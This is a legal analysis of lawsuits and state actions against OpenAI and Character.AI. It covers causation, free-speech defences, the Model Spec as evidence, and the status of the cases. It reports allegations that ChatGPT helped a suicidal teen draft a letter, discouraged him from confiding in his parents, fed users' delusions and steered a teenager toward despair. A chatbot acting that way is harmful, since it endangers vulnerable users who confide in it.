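Courts have traditionally regarded suicide as the person's own independent act, so they do not treat someone else's negligence as its legal cause. They make exceptions, for instance when the defendant's conduct caused a mental state in which the person could no longer control the impulse. The parents of a teenager who spent hours every night with ChatGPT can argue for such an exception, but they will need experts to support it.

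When a user harms somebody else, the parties dispute whether the company could have foreseen it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in one of the Florida State University suits, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That argument would be harder to make in the Doe case, because OpenAI allegedly had warnings about the man.

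Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### Free speech

With few exceptions, the First Amendment protects books and films whose audiences later harm themselves, and chatbot companies want the same protection. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' replies were speech, including any that allegedly led to a suicide. Judge Conway wasn't persuaded because, according to Futurism, the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She did, however, dismiss a claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

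Conway found only that the companies had not shown, at an early stage, that the Constitution barred the suit (Claims Journal, 2025). She didn't rule that chatbot output can never be speech, and she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive information. Other judges don't have to follow her ruling. The same dispute has since arisen in the Florida State University litigation, where a widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

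The free-speech argument seems weakest against requirements that have little to do with what the chatbot writes, such as checking ages or having a person review flagged accounts. It is stronger against a rule requiring a chatbot to contradict its users, because a court would then be telling a company what its product must say about disputed facts. A statute requiring chatbots to correct false premises might well fail for that reason, even if one requiring crisis referrals survived.

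### A specification in evidence

A published behaviour specification can help either side in a lawsuit. A company's own rules don't set the legal standard of care, but a jury can consider them as evidence of what the company thought was safe and feasible. If GPT-4o helped Adam write a letter to his parents while OpenAI's rules banned enabling self-harm, his parents can argue that the product didn't behave as OpenAI intended. OpenAI can cite the same ban to show that nobody there wanted ChatGPT to encourage suicide, which matters a great deal if the plaintiffs have to prove that OpenAI acted deliberately.

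This creates a problem for both sides. The more OpenAI stresses that its rules prohibited the replies, the more it concedes that it couldn't make the model follow them. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's rules caused the replies, so they have to show that the model learned from those rules and explain why it didn't follow the ones that would have protected Adam. They can argue in the alternative that the rules caused the replies or that the model didn't follow the protective ones, but they should probably emphasize the second theory, because the texts support it better.

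Courts generally don't let a jury treat a safety improvement made after a death as an admission of negligence, since that would discourage companies from making improvements. California's courts don't extend this protection to strict product liability, but the federal rule does cover design defects and missing warnings. OpenAI published its October 2025 section on delusions after both deaths in Old Greenwich. The estate of Suzanne Adams is suing in state court and could probably use the section as evidence of a defect. Her son's estate is suing in federal court and probably couldn't, though it might use the section to show that a safer rule was feasible if OpenAI denied that.

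OpenAI says the Model Spec is "not a claim" about how its models already behave. That statement may protect the company from accusations of deceiving customers, but it is a weaker defense against accusations that the product was unsafe.

### OpenAI's defence in Raine

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raine suit on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of his chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it.

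The company also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. In addition, it invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. Courts have not settled whether that law covers text generated by a company's own model, and the argument looks difficult because nobody else wrote ChatGPT's replies.

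The hundred referrals are the most substantial point. They are evidence of some care, and they make it harder to portray ChatGPT as only ever drawing Adam in. But a product that worked a hundred times can still be defective, and the central allegation concerns what the chatbot did in the final exchanges. If ChatGPT kept giving the same referral to someone who kept coming back, a jury might take the number of referrals as proof that OpenAI could detect the danger and did too little about it.

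His earlier history is relevant to causation but doesn't settle it, because a chatbot can be a substantial factor in the death of someone who was already at risk. OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either the company's or the family's account of them.

The terms of use are the weakest part of the defence. Product makers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a teenager confiding suicidal thoughts to a chatbot he first used for homework is easy to foresee. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it had been programmed to act. He also said the company had ignored the changes to its Model Spec and the replies that allegedly discouraged Adam from confiding in his parents. Edelson's point about programming overstates what OpenAI's rules said about self-harm, but the rules did tell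 ChatGPT to stay in such conversations, which is enough to defeat the argument from the terms of use.

### Where the cases stand

Courts have so far decided mostly where these cases should be heard.

| Case | What a court has decided | What is still only alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated California suits, including Raine and Adams | One San Francisco court will handle them together | That ChatGPT was defective and caused the harm |
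| Soelberg's estate v. OpenAI | The federal case can proceed alongside the Adams suit | That ChatGPT contributed to his suicide |
| Doe v. OpenAI | The former boyfriend's account stays blocked, and OpenAI must hand over his chat logs | That ChatGPT fed his delusions and OpenAI ignored warnings |
| Florida v. OpenAI | The case belongs in state court | That ChatGPT is a public nuisance and OpenAI misled consumers |
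| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Most claims could proceed; the parties later settled | That the app caused her son's death |

The Superior Court of California granted coordination of 12 suits on 3 February 2026. Five of the original eight suits concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Allan Brooks, whose transcripts Steven Adler studied, brought another. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam's father and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it, perhaps because they feared delay. The judge paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over, so neither side could file discovery motions or pursue challenges to the complaints. When the state's Judicial Council approved the plan in March, *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) reported ten cases in the first batch. No trial date appears to have been announced.

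On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expects to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no known mental health problems. His family alleges that, over three months, ChatGPT steered him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If the allegation is accurate, a classifier designed to detect personal distress might have found little to flag until late in the conversations. The other two plaintiffs say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, and both are recovering.

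On 13 April 2026, a federal judge denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss the case brought by Soelberg's estate. OpenAI had asked him to defer to the state courts, and he refused because resolving the Adams case might not resolve this one. The estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, accurately lists the ruling as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but this could mislead because the judge didn't consider whether the claims were sound.

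The Doe case may produce the most useful evidence. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers her former boyfriend's chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Doe's lawyers should be able to see from the logs whether ChatGPT disputed his theories at first and later agreed with them, as his email suggested.

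### What the states want

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, after opening an investigation that he later widened to possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). One of his claims is public nuisance, which states have also used against opioid makers. A public nuisance harms the community as a whole, and a court can order the defendant to remove its cause. OpenAI tried to have the case heard in federal court, but a judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

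Two weeks later Uthmeier asked for an emergency injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). That goes much further than any of the state laws above. The court seems not to have ruled by early December. A ban on new models could harm the users it is meant to protect, since OpenAI's recent models have mostly handled delusions and self-harm better than its older ones.

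Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under its consumer protection laws, alleging that the company marketed its chatbots as harmless entertainment while exposing children to content that encouraged self-harm. Pennsylvania sued on 5 May, alleging that some of the company's chatbots pose as licensed medical practitioners and supply licence numbers, and that this amounts to practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Pennsylvania doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused anyone's death, so its case may be easier to win than a suit over a suicide.

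In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots' effects on children. It was using its power to gather information and didn't accuse any of them of breaking the law.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Megan Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it meant no appeals court would review Judge Conway's ruling on whether chatbot output is speech and whether the app is a product. A court may next consider both questions when it rules on OpenAI's motions to dismiss the Florida State University suits, in which the user was planning to kill other people, not himself.
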